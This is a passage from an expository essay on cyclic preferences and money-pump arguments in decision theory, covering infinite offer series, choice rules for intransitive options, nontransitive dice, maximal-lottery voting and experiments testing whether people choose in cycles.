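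The usual remedy is to cap utility, so that no prize, however large, is worth more than a fixed amount. That means giving up expected value, since later dollars must count for less than earlier ones. Arntzenius and colleagues are reluctant to require a cap. They imagine Methuselah saying that he would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance of extra life, however small, if it offered enough years, and they see nothing incoherent in this.

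### Offers without an end

An agent can also lose through an endless series of offers. Arntzenius and colleagues retell McGee's example, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands tails. The first bet pays $3 if tails comes on the first toss. The second costs $4 if tails comes on the first toss and pays $9 if it first comes on the second. The third costs $10 if tails first comes on the second toss and pays $21 if it first comes on the third, and so on. The first three bets have expected values of $1.50, 25 cents and 12.5 cents, and each later bet has half the expected value of the one before.

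An agent who takes the first ten bets has a 1-in-1,024 chance of winning $3,069 and a 511-in-512 chance of losing $1. If she takes them all, she loses $1 no matter when tails comes, because each win is a dollar smaller than the loss on the next bet. If she has to choose all her bets at once, she can choose a list that ends at some point. No endpoint is best, since one more bet always raises the expected value, but any finite list is better than taking them all.

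#### When refusing ends the series

Gustafsson considers a series in which the exploiter keeps offering the agent more money. She can refuse at any point and leave with what she has, but if she never refuses, she has to return it all and pay a penalty. Each offer looks worth accepting, so her harmless preference for more money may seem to force her to lose some. If it does, money-pump arguments would count against harmless preferences too.

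He answers that rationality can't require her to accept every offer. If it did, she would know at the first offer that accepting leads to the penalty, whereas refusing lets her leave with what she already has. So she should refuse, which contradicts the requirement to accept. He argues that rationality can't even permit her to accept every offer, given a further principle against risking an outcome worse than any she could rationally reach by refusing.

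She still has to decide where to stop. Gustafsson tentatively suggests that she should refuse the first offer, since any later stopping point would be arbitrary and she wouldn't find it convincing when she got there. She would give up money she could have had, but she wouldn't pay for anything she could have kept. This is strange, because someone who arbitrarily stops after $1,000 does better. When there is no best option, Arntzenius and colleagues prefer only to rank the choices, so that stopping later is better than stopping earlier and no choice is simply the rational one.

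#### When the offers keep coming

Gustafsson's proof works because refusing ends the series. In another puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one after another. She can safely take any finite number, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden. Above all she wants to stay, and then to eat as much apple as possible. Refusing one piece doesn't stop Satan from offering the next.

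Suppose Eve is sure that taking or refusing a piece won't affect what she does later. If she is going to take infinitely many of the other pieces, she will have to leave even if she refuses this one. If she isn't, taking this one won't make her leave. Either way she gets more apple by taking it, so she takes every piece and has to leave. The contradiction that protected the other agent doesn't arise here, because Eve can foresee this outcome and still have no reason to refuse any given piece.

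Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve is perfectly rational. In their view, she suffers because she can't bind herself to a plan, which isn't a failure of rationality. Meacham (2010) argues in *Binding and Its Consequences* that we should reject this way of excusing a decision rule. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* concludes that if solutions like binding fail, examples like Eve's show that money-pump arguments are invalid.

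The excuse is too generous as it stands, because the candidate with cyclic preferences could use it too. He would have kept contract A without paying anything if he could have bound himself to refuse the dean's offers. As Russell and Isaacs point out about a related case, appealing to a lack of control over one's future self has nothing special to do with infinity.

A defender of money pumps therefore needs another difference between Eve and the candidate. One is that transitive preferences would have saved him, whereas Eve's are already transitive. To protect her by changing her preferences, we would have to tell her to stop wanting more apple or to stop caring about the Garden, and neither desire seems irrational.

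## What should an agent choose when every option loses to another?

A money pump offers options one swap at a time. Suppose instead that an agent who follows the majority-wins rule can choose one of lotteries A, B and C for free, with all three available at once. The usual advice, which Gustafsson calls the Maximization Rule, is that she may choose an option if and only if she prefers no other available option to it. But she prefers C to A, A to B and B to C, so the Maximization Rule doesn't permit her to choose any of them.

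Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, describe such a chooser as frozen, because whichever ticket she considers, she finds a better one. They suggest that she may then reconsider her preferences and probably change them to remove the cycle. This objection doesn't require an exploiter or a fee, but it does assume that her preferences between pairs settle what she should take from all three, which Levy denied in the case of Mr. S. and his three jobs. Someone who denies this still has to say which ticket she should take.

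Rubinstein and Segal also qualify their criticism. Someone who can't work out the odds might compare two lotteries by trying each once and preferring whichever paid more. If she does this for each pair, with new draws every time, her preferences form a cycle only some of the time. With our three lotteries, the chance that she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is 2/3 × 2/3 × 5/9 = 20/81. The chance of the opposite cycle is 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/9 = 4/81. The total chance of a cycle is therefore 8/27, or about 30%.

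Rubinstein and Segal proved that the chance of a circle among three lotteries with no payouts in common is at most 8/27. Their example that reaches this limit is our A, B and C with every payout lowered by one. If the agent also remembers what each lottery paid in the previous comparison, the limit falls to 1/4. But as the number of similar lotteries grows, the chance of a circle that runs through all of them approaches 1.

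None of this helps an agent who follows the majority-wins rule. She compares the actual chances, so she finds the same cycle every time.

### The lottery most likely to pay the most

The agent could compare all three lotteries at once and take the one most likely to pay the most. If all three are run, A pays the most when it pays $4m and C pays $2m, which has a probability of 4/9. C pays the most whenever it pays $5m, which has a probability of 3/9. B pays the most only when A pays $1m and C pays $2m, which has a probability of 2/9. By this rule, she should take A.

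This is a natural way to extend the majority-wins rule, and it gives a definite answer. If we again treat the nine possible rolls as voters, it is the same as electing the candidate with the most first places.

The drawback is that adding an option can reverse her choice. If only A and C are available, she takes C, because it has a 5/9 chance of paying more than A. If B is also available, she takes A, even though she doesn't want B and adding it doesn't change what A or C pays.

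Such reversals don't require a cycle. Bar-Hillel and Margalit report an example of Colin Blyth's, in which a man in a cafeteria always picks the pie most likely to be the tastiest. Blyth's numbers for a similar contest can serve as scores for how much he enjoys each pie:

| Pie | Possible scores | Average | Chance of being the tastiest of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 3 (always) | 3 | 29% |
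| Blueberry | 2 (56%), 4 (22%), 6 (22%) | 3.32 | 33% |
| Cherry | 1 (51%), 5 (49%) | 2.96 | 38% |

Pairwise comparisons put the pies in a consistent order. Apple usually beats both of the others, and blueberry usually beats cherry. So when the cafeteria has apple and cherry, the diner takes apple. When it also has blueberry, he takes cherry, which ranks last both in pairwise comparisons and in average score. Bar-Hillel and Margalit find this even harder to accept than a cycle among pies.

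The reversal makes sense when there is a prize for coming first. Blyth pointed out that a race in heats is a different contest from one in which everyone runs together. A runner who is good at beating one rival may be bad at beating two, so a bettor should change her bet when a third runner joins. Taking the lottery most likely to pay the most is therefore right for an agent who wins something only if her ticket pays more than both others, but it is hard to defend for an agent who just keeps what her ticket pays.

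### Remembering the lotteries traded away

Comparing all three lotteries also suggests a reply to the money pump. Once an agent has seen all three and remembers them, she knows that A is the most likely to pay the most, so perhaps she will stop at A and lose at most two small fees.

To test this reply, suppose she doesn't know which offers are coming, but every lottery she has met still counts in her comparisons. Once she has met all three, she ranks A first, C second and B third.

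| She starts with | What she does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pays for C, refuses B, then pays to get A back | A, less two fees |
| B | Pays for A, then refuses C | A, less one fee |
| C | Pays for B, pays for A, then refuses C | A, less two fees |

She pays at most two fees, so nobody can ruin her this way. But if she starts with A, she pays twice for a ticket she already had. Gustafsson's argument requires only one such payment, though it also requires that she know the offers in advance.

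If she does know them, her memory protects her better. In the upfront pump, the exploiter asks for a fee to go away, then offers B for A, and finally C for A. An agent who counts all three lotteries throughout will keep A at the last offer. She expects this from the start, so she has no reason to pay the fee.

But at the last offer B is gone, and she can have only A or C. If she had never heard of B, she would have accepted C for A. Now she refuses the same trade because of a ticket she can no longer get. Gustafsson would object, as before, that a choice should depend only on the options still available.

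That objection is persuasive if B has disappeared, but weaker if B is still in the contest. Suppose three people hold one ticket each, and a bonus goes to whoever holds the ticket that pays the most. Then B affects her chances of winning the bonus even if she can't have it, and she is right to prefer A to C. So B is relevant if it can still affect what she gets, but not merely because she remembers it.

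Her memory also protects her because, once she has seen all three lotteries, she chooses among them as someone with the transitive ranking A, C, B would. This makes the reply a poor defence of cyclic preferences, since she is safe only as long as she does not act on one of them.

The new ranking is also unstable. Suppose an exploiter shows her a fourth independent lottery, D, which pays $4.5m with chance 1/3 and otherwise nothing. D often beats A, but it never beats C's $5m. Of the four, C is now the most likely to pay the most, with a chance of 9/27, against 8/27 for A, 6/27 for D and 4/27 for B. If she holds A, she will now pay to swap it for C, although she had settled on A and doesn't want D.

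### Picking a die against an opponent

Cycles are less puzzling when an opponent is also choosing. Suppose two players each pick die A, B or C without seeing the other's choice. They roll, and whoever rolls lower pays the other $1. If they pick the same die, neither has an advantage. No single die is safe, because an opponent who guesses it can pick the die that beats it.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player can protect herself by picking each throw with equal probability, but the same strategy fails with these dice. An opponent who always picked A would gain about 7 cents a game on average, because A's advantage over B is larger than its disadvantage against C.

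The safe probabilities are the ones that keep the opponent from gaining on average, whichever die he picks. If he picks A, he gains an average of 1/3 of a dollar against B and loses an average of 1/9 against C, so she has to pick C three times as often as B. If he picks B, he loses 1/3 of a dollar against A and gains the same against C, so she has to pick A and C equally often. She therefore picks A with probability 3/7, B with probability 1/7 and C with probability 3/7.

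The table shows what each of her dice contributes to her average profit:

| Opponent's die | From picking A (3/7) | From picking B (1/7) | From picking C (3/7) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −$1/21 | +$1/21 | 0 |
| B | +$1/7 | 0 | −$1/7 | 0 |
| C | −$1/21 | +$1/21 | 0 | 0 |

She breaks even whatever he does. If both players use these probabilities, neither can do better by changing strategy, so game theorists call the pair of strategies an equilibrium. Picking a die this way and rolling it gives each number the same chance as rolling a single seven-faced die numbered 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5.

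The mixture's only benefit is protecting her from an opponent who might outguess her. Against someone who always picks B, she breaks even with the mixture but could gain 33 cents a game by always picking A. Nobody is trying to outguess the agent choosing among three free tickets, so that agent doesn't have this reason to pick at random.

#### Choosing first

If the opponent sees her die before he picks his own, she can't protect herself by choosing at random. She should take A and lose an average of 11 cents a game when he picks C. If she took B or C, she would lose an average of 33 cents a game to the die that beats it.

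Finkelstein and Thorp analyse a larger version of this game, played with a bucket of their 31 non-standard six-sided dice. One player takes a die and shows it to the other, who then takes a different one. They roll, and the player with the lower number pays one unit to the other.

The player who chooses second always has an advantage, because each of the 31 dice loses to another. But if the first player chooses 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, which is one of the best first choices, the second player gains only 1/36 of a unit per game on average. A best reply is 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, which wins on 15 of the 36 pairs of faces, loses on 14 and ties on 7.

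A careless first player does much worse. If she takes 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6, her opponent can take 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 and gain 14/36 of a unit.

Finkelstein and Thorp leave the ordinary die out of the bucket because it breaks even against every die they allow, so the first player could take it and lose nothing on average. Including it would also give an agent who follows the majority-wins rule a permissible choice. She prefers none of the other 31 dice to the ordinary one, so the Maximization Rule permits her to take it, even though her preferences among the others still form cycles. The rule leaves her with no permissible choice only when every option loses to another.

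### Letting a draw decide

The safe mixture can also settle an election. When three candidates beat one another in a circle, each candidate's probability of winning is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the nine-vote version of our example, A beats B and B beats C by three votes each, and C beats A by one, so A and C each get a 3/7 chance and B gets 1/7.

This method is called maximal lotteries. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces it to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and to Peter Fishburn, who proposed it independently in 1984 and studied it in more detail. Kreweras's version ignored the margins of the pairwise votes, so it would give our three candidates equal chances. If one candidate beats all the others, the method elects that candidate for certain.

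*Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) explains maximal lotteries as a game in which two players, Alice and Bob, each name a candidate. Alice's score is the share of voters who prefer her candidate to Bob's. If she draws her candidate from a maximal lottery, she gets at least half of the voters on average, whatever Bob does. So no other candidate or lottery would win more than half of the voters against it on average.

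Voting methods that don't use chance have their own defects, even if leaving an election partly to chance may seem odd. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) proves that no method without chance can satisfy two attractive conditions together. One is that if two separate groups of voters would accept the same result, they should still accept it when they vote together. The other is that adding near-copies of one candidate shouldn't affect the other candidates' chances.

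The draw is used here to treat voters fairly when their majorities conflict, but a single agent can use it for a different reason. By the majority-wins rule, she is indifferent between the 3/7, 1/7, 3/7 draw and each of the three lotteries, because the draw breaks even against all of them. She therefore prefers none of them to the draw, and the Maximization Rule lets her take it. Kreweras and Fishburn showed that such a draw always exists, so an agent who can draw at random always has an option the rule permits.

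The draw may help her only briefly, though. Suppose she draws A while C is still available. She prefers C to A, so she wants to swap, and an exploiter could wait for the draw and then charge her for the lottery she prefers to the one she got. Elections and the dice game avoid this problem because an election result is binding and the players roll before anyone can change dice. If nothing similar prevents her from swapping, she has to stick to the result against her own preference, which is the difficulty resolute choice already faced.

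### Ruling out only the worst

Another response is to accept that an agent who chooses from a cycle will always prefer some other option to the one she chooses. Gustafsson replaces the Maximization Rule with the Uncovered-Choice Rule. Under this rule, she may choose an option unless she prefers some other option both to it and to everything she ranks below it.

Suppose her options are A, B, C and A less $0.9m. She may not take A less $0.9m, because she prefers A both to it and to B, the only option she ranks below A less $0.9m. She may take A, because although she prefers C to A, she doesn't prefer C to B, which she ranks below A. For similar reasons she may take B or C. So she may take any of the three lotteries for free, but she may not pay $0.9m for A.

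The rule assumes only that she shouldn't take an option when another does better in all of these comparisons. She may pick any of the rest. This would suit someone who thinks A, B and C are all defensible choices, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know which one to take.

She could compare two lotteries, discard the loser, and compare the winner with the third. But the order of the comparisons would then decide the result, as in the knockout between the three runners, because the lottery she leaves out of the first comparison always wins. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that such procedures end the search, but the choice may be arbitrary.

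The Uncovered-Choice Rule allows a milder form of the earlier reversal. When only A and C are available, the agent must choose C, but when B is also available, she may choose A.

The rule also doesn't protect her from the simple pump if she plans naively, as the candidate did when he aimed for contract B. The rule allows her to aim for lottery B. Once she has swapped her way from A to B, the exploiter offers her A for $0.9m. The rule forbade that choice while she could still have A for free, but now she can only keep B or take A less $0.9m. She prefers A less $0.9m, so she pays. If she still counted A for free as an option, the rule would forbid the payment and she would keep B. But Gustafsson applies the rule only to options she can still get, so on his view she has no reason to refuse.

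## Do people choose in cycles, and have they been exploited?

People often give different answers when asked the same question twice, which makes it hard to find out whether their preferences are cyclic.

### Mistakes and changes of mind

Suppose a woman ranks A above B and B above C, but has a 10% chance of picking the wrong option in any pairwise choice. If she errs only when comparing A with C, she will seem to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The chance of this is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%. If she gets that comparison right but errs on the other two, she will show the opposite cycle, which has a 0.9% chance. So in a group of people like her, about 9% would show a cycle although none of them has cyclic preferences. One cycle would also be nine times as common as the other, so even a large imbalance between the two is weak evidence of cyclic preferences.

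People may also change their minds. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober imagine a student called Jim who meets his advisor three times a week and always offers her two of three meeting places. She picks the place closer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. She picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times out of 30, the library over the coffee shop 20 times out of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times out of 30. Jim suspects her of having cyclic preferences, but her ranking on each day is transitive, and the cycle appears only when the three days are combined, as it does with the votes of Condorcet's three voters.

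If someone's preferences change but are transitive at every moment, the proportions for the three choices in a cycle can add up to at most 2. The same limit applies to the chances of winning for three dice in a circle. The proportions for Jim's advisor add up to exactly 2. Another student's advisor picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and C over A 30% of the time, which adds up to 2.1. Changes of mind alone can't produce those figures, though carelessness could.

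Researchers can separate mistakes from preferences by asking every question twice. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, use how often people contradict themselves to estimate how often they err. Someone who errs 10% of the time gives two different answers to the same question 18% of the time. If her real preferences are transitive, she would show the same false cycle in both rounds less than 1% of the time, whereas someone with the same error rate whose real preferences are cyclic would show that cycle in both rounds about 53% of the time. The method assumes that people's real preferences stay the same between the two rounds.

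### Eight students and five gambles

For decades the best-known evidence of cyclic preferences was an experiment that Tversky published in 1969. The first of his five gambles gave a 7/24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less than the one before but had a 1/24 higher chance of winning, so the last gave an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Students saw the chances only as coloured sectors on a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected some students to choose the larger prize when the chances looked similar, and the better chance when the difference was obvious.

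Tversky tried this on 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose first answers showed signs of the pattern. Over five weeks, each made every comparison 20 times. One student took the larger prize in 75% to 85% of his choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time. Six of the eight had majority choices that formed a cycle, and Tversky judged the result statistically significant for five.

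He also gave 36 other students a single session each. Thirteen showed the pattern with these gambles, but only six did when the chances rose in steps twice as large.

In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that Tversky had used the wrong statistical distribution. With the correct distribution, only one student's result was statistically significant. Regenwetter and colleagues add that a cycle in someone's majority choices wouldn't prove much, as the example of Jim's advisor shows. They instead tested whether the students' choices broke the limit on changes of mind. Six students exceeded the limit, but only one did so by a statistically significant amount.

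The student who chose the $5.00 gamble so rarely over the $4.00 one shows how this can be. He picked $5.00 over $4.25 in 45% of his choices and $4.25 over $4.00 in 85%. If he always had some transitive ranking, he should have picked $5.00 over $4.00 at least 30% of the time, or six times in 20, but he did so three times. Across all his choices, Regenwetter and colleagues calculate that chance alone would produce departures this large about a third of the time.

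They then repeated the experiment with 18 students in Illinois, without screening anyone. The students chose among updated versions of the original gambles, among five gambles that each had an expected value of about $8.80, and among chances of winning prizes such as film rentals or paperbacks. Of the 54 sets of choices, only two exceeded the limit significantly, both from the same student, which is no more than one would expect by chance.

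This is good evidence that the original experiment proved less than its reputation suggested. It is weaker evidence that people are transitive, because people with cyclic preferences can also pass the test. Someone who has one cycle half the time and the opposite cycle the other half will choose each option in a pair half the time, which is well within the limit. Birnbaum (2011) disputed the method in a published comment, *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*.

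Psychologists also still disagree about how people make such choices. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery, Luckman and colleagues, 2024) compares accounts in which people weigh every feature against the others with accounts in which they don't.

### Lotteries modelled on the dice

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, used the dice paradox to design lotteries that might produce cycles. They gave 100 students at the University of Warwick eleven sets of three lotteries, including one set as a control. Each student made every pairwise choice twice, and at the end played one randomly chosen question for real money. This set produced the most cycles:

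| Lottery | Payout | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Likely £15 | £15 with chance 2/3, £3 with chance 1/3 | £11 |
| Sure £10 | £10 | £10 |
| Long shot | £27 with chance 1/3, £5 with chance 2/3 | £12.33 |

The chances that one option pays more than another are the same as for A, B and C in the running example. An agent who follows the majority-wins rule would therefore prefer the likely £15 to the sure £10, the sure £10 to the long shot, and the long shot to the likely £15.

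With these three lotteries, 59 students chose in a cycle in the first round, 60 in the second, and 34 in both. But most of the cycles ran the other way round, with students preferring the sure £10 to the likely £15, the long shot to the sure £10, and the likely £15 to the long shot.

Across the ten sets other than the control, about 26% of the patterns were cycles, compared with 6% in the control. Mistakes don't seem to explain most of them. Cycles were more common among students who gave the same three answers twice, at 117 of 366 repeated patterns (32%), whereas they should have been rarer there if most were mistakes. Students who contradicted themselves less also tended to produce more cycles.

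Butler and Pogrebna tested whether the students were changing their minds, like Jim's advisor, by also asking them to rank all three lotteries together. Anyone who ranks the sure £10 first must rank it above the long shot. In pairwise choices, the students took the sure £10 over the long shot only 35.5% of the time. If they were switching among transitive rankings, they should therefore have ranked the sure £10 first at most 35.5% of the time, but they did so 48.5% of the time.

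The third lottery seems to have affected how students compared the other two. Butler and Pogrebna suggest that people look mainly at the large prize when they compare a long shot with a sure sum, but pay more attention to the chances when the likely £15 is also on offer. This fits Levy's claim that preferences between pairs don't determine what someone would choose from all three. It also means that many of these students had no difficulty choosing when they saw all three lotteries together.

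The cycles were sensitive to small changes. When Butler and Pogrebna raised the lowest payout of the likely £15 from £3 to £5 and changed the long shot to £30 or £3, the number of cycles over the two rounds fell from 119 to 42 out of 200.

#### Asking how many cycles were real

Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, applied the method of repeated questions to the same data. He allowed each comparison its own error rate and estimated how many students really had each pattern of preferences. Three of the eleven sets gave convincing evidence of cycles:

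| Likely prize, sure sum and long-shot prize | Students who repeated the reverse cycle | Estimated share who had it | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| £15, £10, £27 | 26 | 51% | 40–62% |
| £9, £6, £16 | 12 | 34% | 19–52% |
| £14, £8, £21 | 17 | 38% | 24–59% |

Averaged over all eleven sets, the estimate was 18%. A model in which every student had transitive preferences failed for eight of the sets.

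The first row of the table should be read with some caution because the model fitted those choices badly. Thirty-three students showed the reverse cycle in the first round but not the second, while only 13 showed it in the second but not the first. Between the rounds, the students had ranked the three lotteries from best to worst, which forces a transitive order and may have influenced their later choices. The model fitted the other two sets well, so the evidence doesn't depend on the first set.

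These rates are unusually high. In Birnbaum and Schmidt's experiment, 127 students and 162 people recruited online compared lotteries such as a 50% chance of $100, a 90% chance of $50, and $37 for sure. The lotteries came from two theories that predict cycles when one option is certain. The estimated share of students with cyclic preferences among these three lotteries was 2% or less, and the results were consistent with nobody having them. The test was sensitive enough that adding three imaginary students who always showed the predicted cycle would have led to rejecting the view that everyone was transitive.

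Other searches have mostly found the same. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008) tested regret theory and found that very few people repeated a cycle. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, measured each person's attitudes and used them to build choices that should have made that person cycle, but saw only a few cycles. Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky Decision Making*, concluded that very few, if any, of their participants had cyclic preferences.

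Most people seem to have transitive preferences over most of the lotteries tested so far, but researchers can design lotteries over which a substantial minority have intransitive preferences. A person can rank nearly everything consistently and still choose in a cycle when a sure sum, a likely prize and a long shot each draw attention to something different.

### Do people choose the likely winner?

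The majority-wins rule describes these choices poorly. It predicts one particular cycle for everyone in eight of the eleven sets. In the three sets with the best evidence of cycles, none of the 100 students showed the predicted cycle twice. The rule did best in a set where seven students did. The most common pattern overall was cautious and transitive, with the sure sum first, the likely prize second and the long shot last. Birnbaum concludes that at most a tiny fraction of the students could have been following the rule. His earlier experiment with Enrico Diecidue, which tested both the majority-wins rule and regret theory, also found very few people who cycled in either direction.

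Birnbaum and Schmidt's lotteries also test the rule without a cycle. If the two lotteries are drawn separately, a 50% chance of $100 pays more than a 90% chance of $50 in 50% of cases and less in 45%. The rule therefore recommends the $100 lottery, but the students chose the other one about two thirds of the time.

The best evidence for the rule comes from experiments Blavatskyy reported in 2003. About 55% of his participants showed the cycle he had predicted from a rule of this kind. But he showed them nine past results for each lottery instead of telling them the probabilities, and Birnbaum and Schmidt suspect that this mattered a great deal. When people have only a list of results, it may be natural for them to count how often one option came out ahead.

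Regret theory seems a better match, since it predicts cycles in the direction that most of the Warwick students took. But the lotteries were independent, and Birnbaum shows that a standard version of the theory produces this cycle only if people compare the payouts as though a single event settled both lotteries, for example by matching the first amount listed for one with the first amount listed for the other. Rearranging the amounts on the screen would test this, because it should reverse some of the cycles if people were matching by position.

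Even a successful test would give the theory limited support, because it can produce six of the eight possible patterns of choice among the three lotteries with different settings.

### Taking money from inconsistent choosers

Most attempts to exploit people in the laboratory have used a different inconsistency, called preference reversal. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described it in 1971. Many people choose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over a bet with a small chance of a large one, yet put a higher price on the second bet.

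In one recorded interview, a man valued a riskier bet at 550 points and a safer one at 400, but insisted that he would rather have the safer one. He therefore preferred the safer bet to the riskier one, the riskier one to 500 points, and 500 points to the safer bet, which is a cycle. When the researcher suggested that he might lower his price for the riskier bet, he said it would be wrong to misstate what the bet was worth. She then proposed a money-pump game. By his own figures, she could sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, exchange it for the safer one, and buy that back for 400, leaving him 150 points poorer each round.

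Other experimenters have used trades like these to make people who reversed their preferences lose money. In many experiments with repeated markets, reversals became less frequent or less systematic as people gained experience. *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Chu and Chu, 1990) reported such a decline.

People who suffer such losses may have worked out what the bets were worth to them, or they may only have learned to name prices that this experimenter couldn't use against them. The experiments also don't show that ordinary markets correct the inconsistency, since a shopper seldom meets a trader who knows all her prices and keeps offering her the same two things.

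A salesman can do something similar without such knowledge. Tversky describes a man who means to buy the simplest version of a car, for $2,089. Power steering would bring the price to $2,167, which seems a negligible difference, so he agrees. He then adds a radio for $47, power brakes for $64, and so on until the price reaches $2,593. At that point he would rather have the simplest car, because all the extras together aren't worth $504 to him. If he has already signed the contract, he has been led step by step to something he likes less than what he first wanted. Unlike the candidate who bought back contract A, though, he gets something for the extra money.

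### What people think of their own cycles

How common cyclic preferences are doesn't settle whether they are rational. Mistakes in long division are common but still mistakes, and a rare preference may be sensible. The money-pump argument concerns what would follow if someone had cyclic preferences, so its strength doesn't depend on how many people have them.

Most of Tversky's students said that preferences should be transitive, and they were confident that theirs were. When one student was shown his own cycle, he said he must have made a mistake, but after hearing the rule that would explain his choices, he called it a reasonable way to choose. Tversky also cites a 1965 study by Kenneth MacCrimmon, in which people tended to change their choices to fit transitivity once they saw that they had violated it.

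This makes it hard to use such people as evidence for cyclic preferences. If someone withdraws a choice as soon as she sees where it leads, the choice was a mistake by her own standards. But her correction doesn't prove that rationality requires transitivity, since she may have wanted to look consistent in front of a researcher. The man with the two bets is a more interesting case, because he saw the conflict and kept both his preference and his prices.

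Tversky doubted that choosing this way was necessarily irrational. Like Bar-Hillel and Margalit, he considered such methods shortcuts that usually lead to a good choice. People who use them assume that nobody has arranged their options to exploit the shortcut, and Tversky pointed out that he had done so in his experiments. This defends the method, but it doesn't show that the car buyer has any reason to keep the extras once he has added up the bill.
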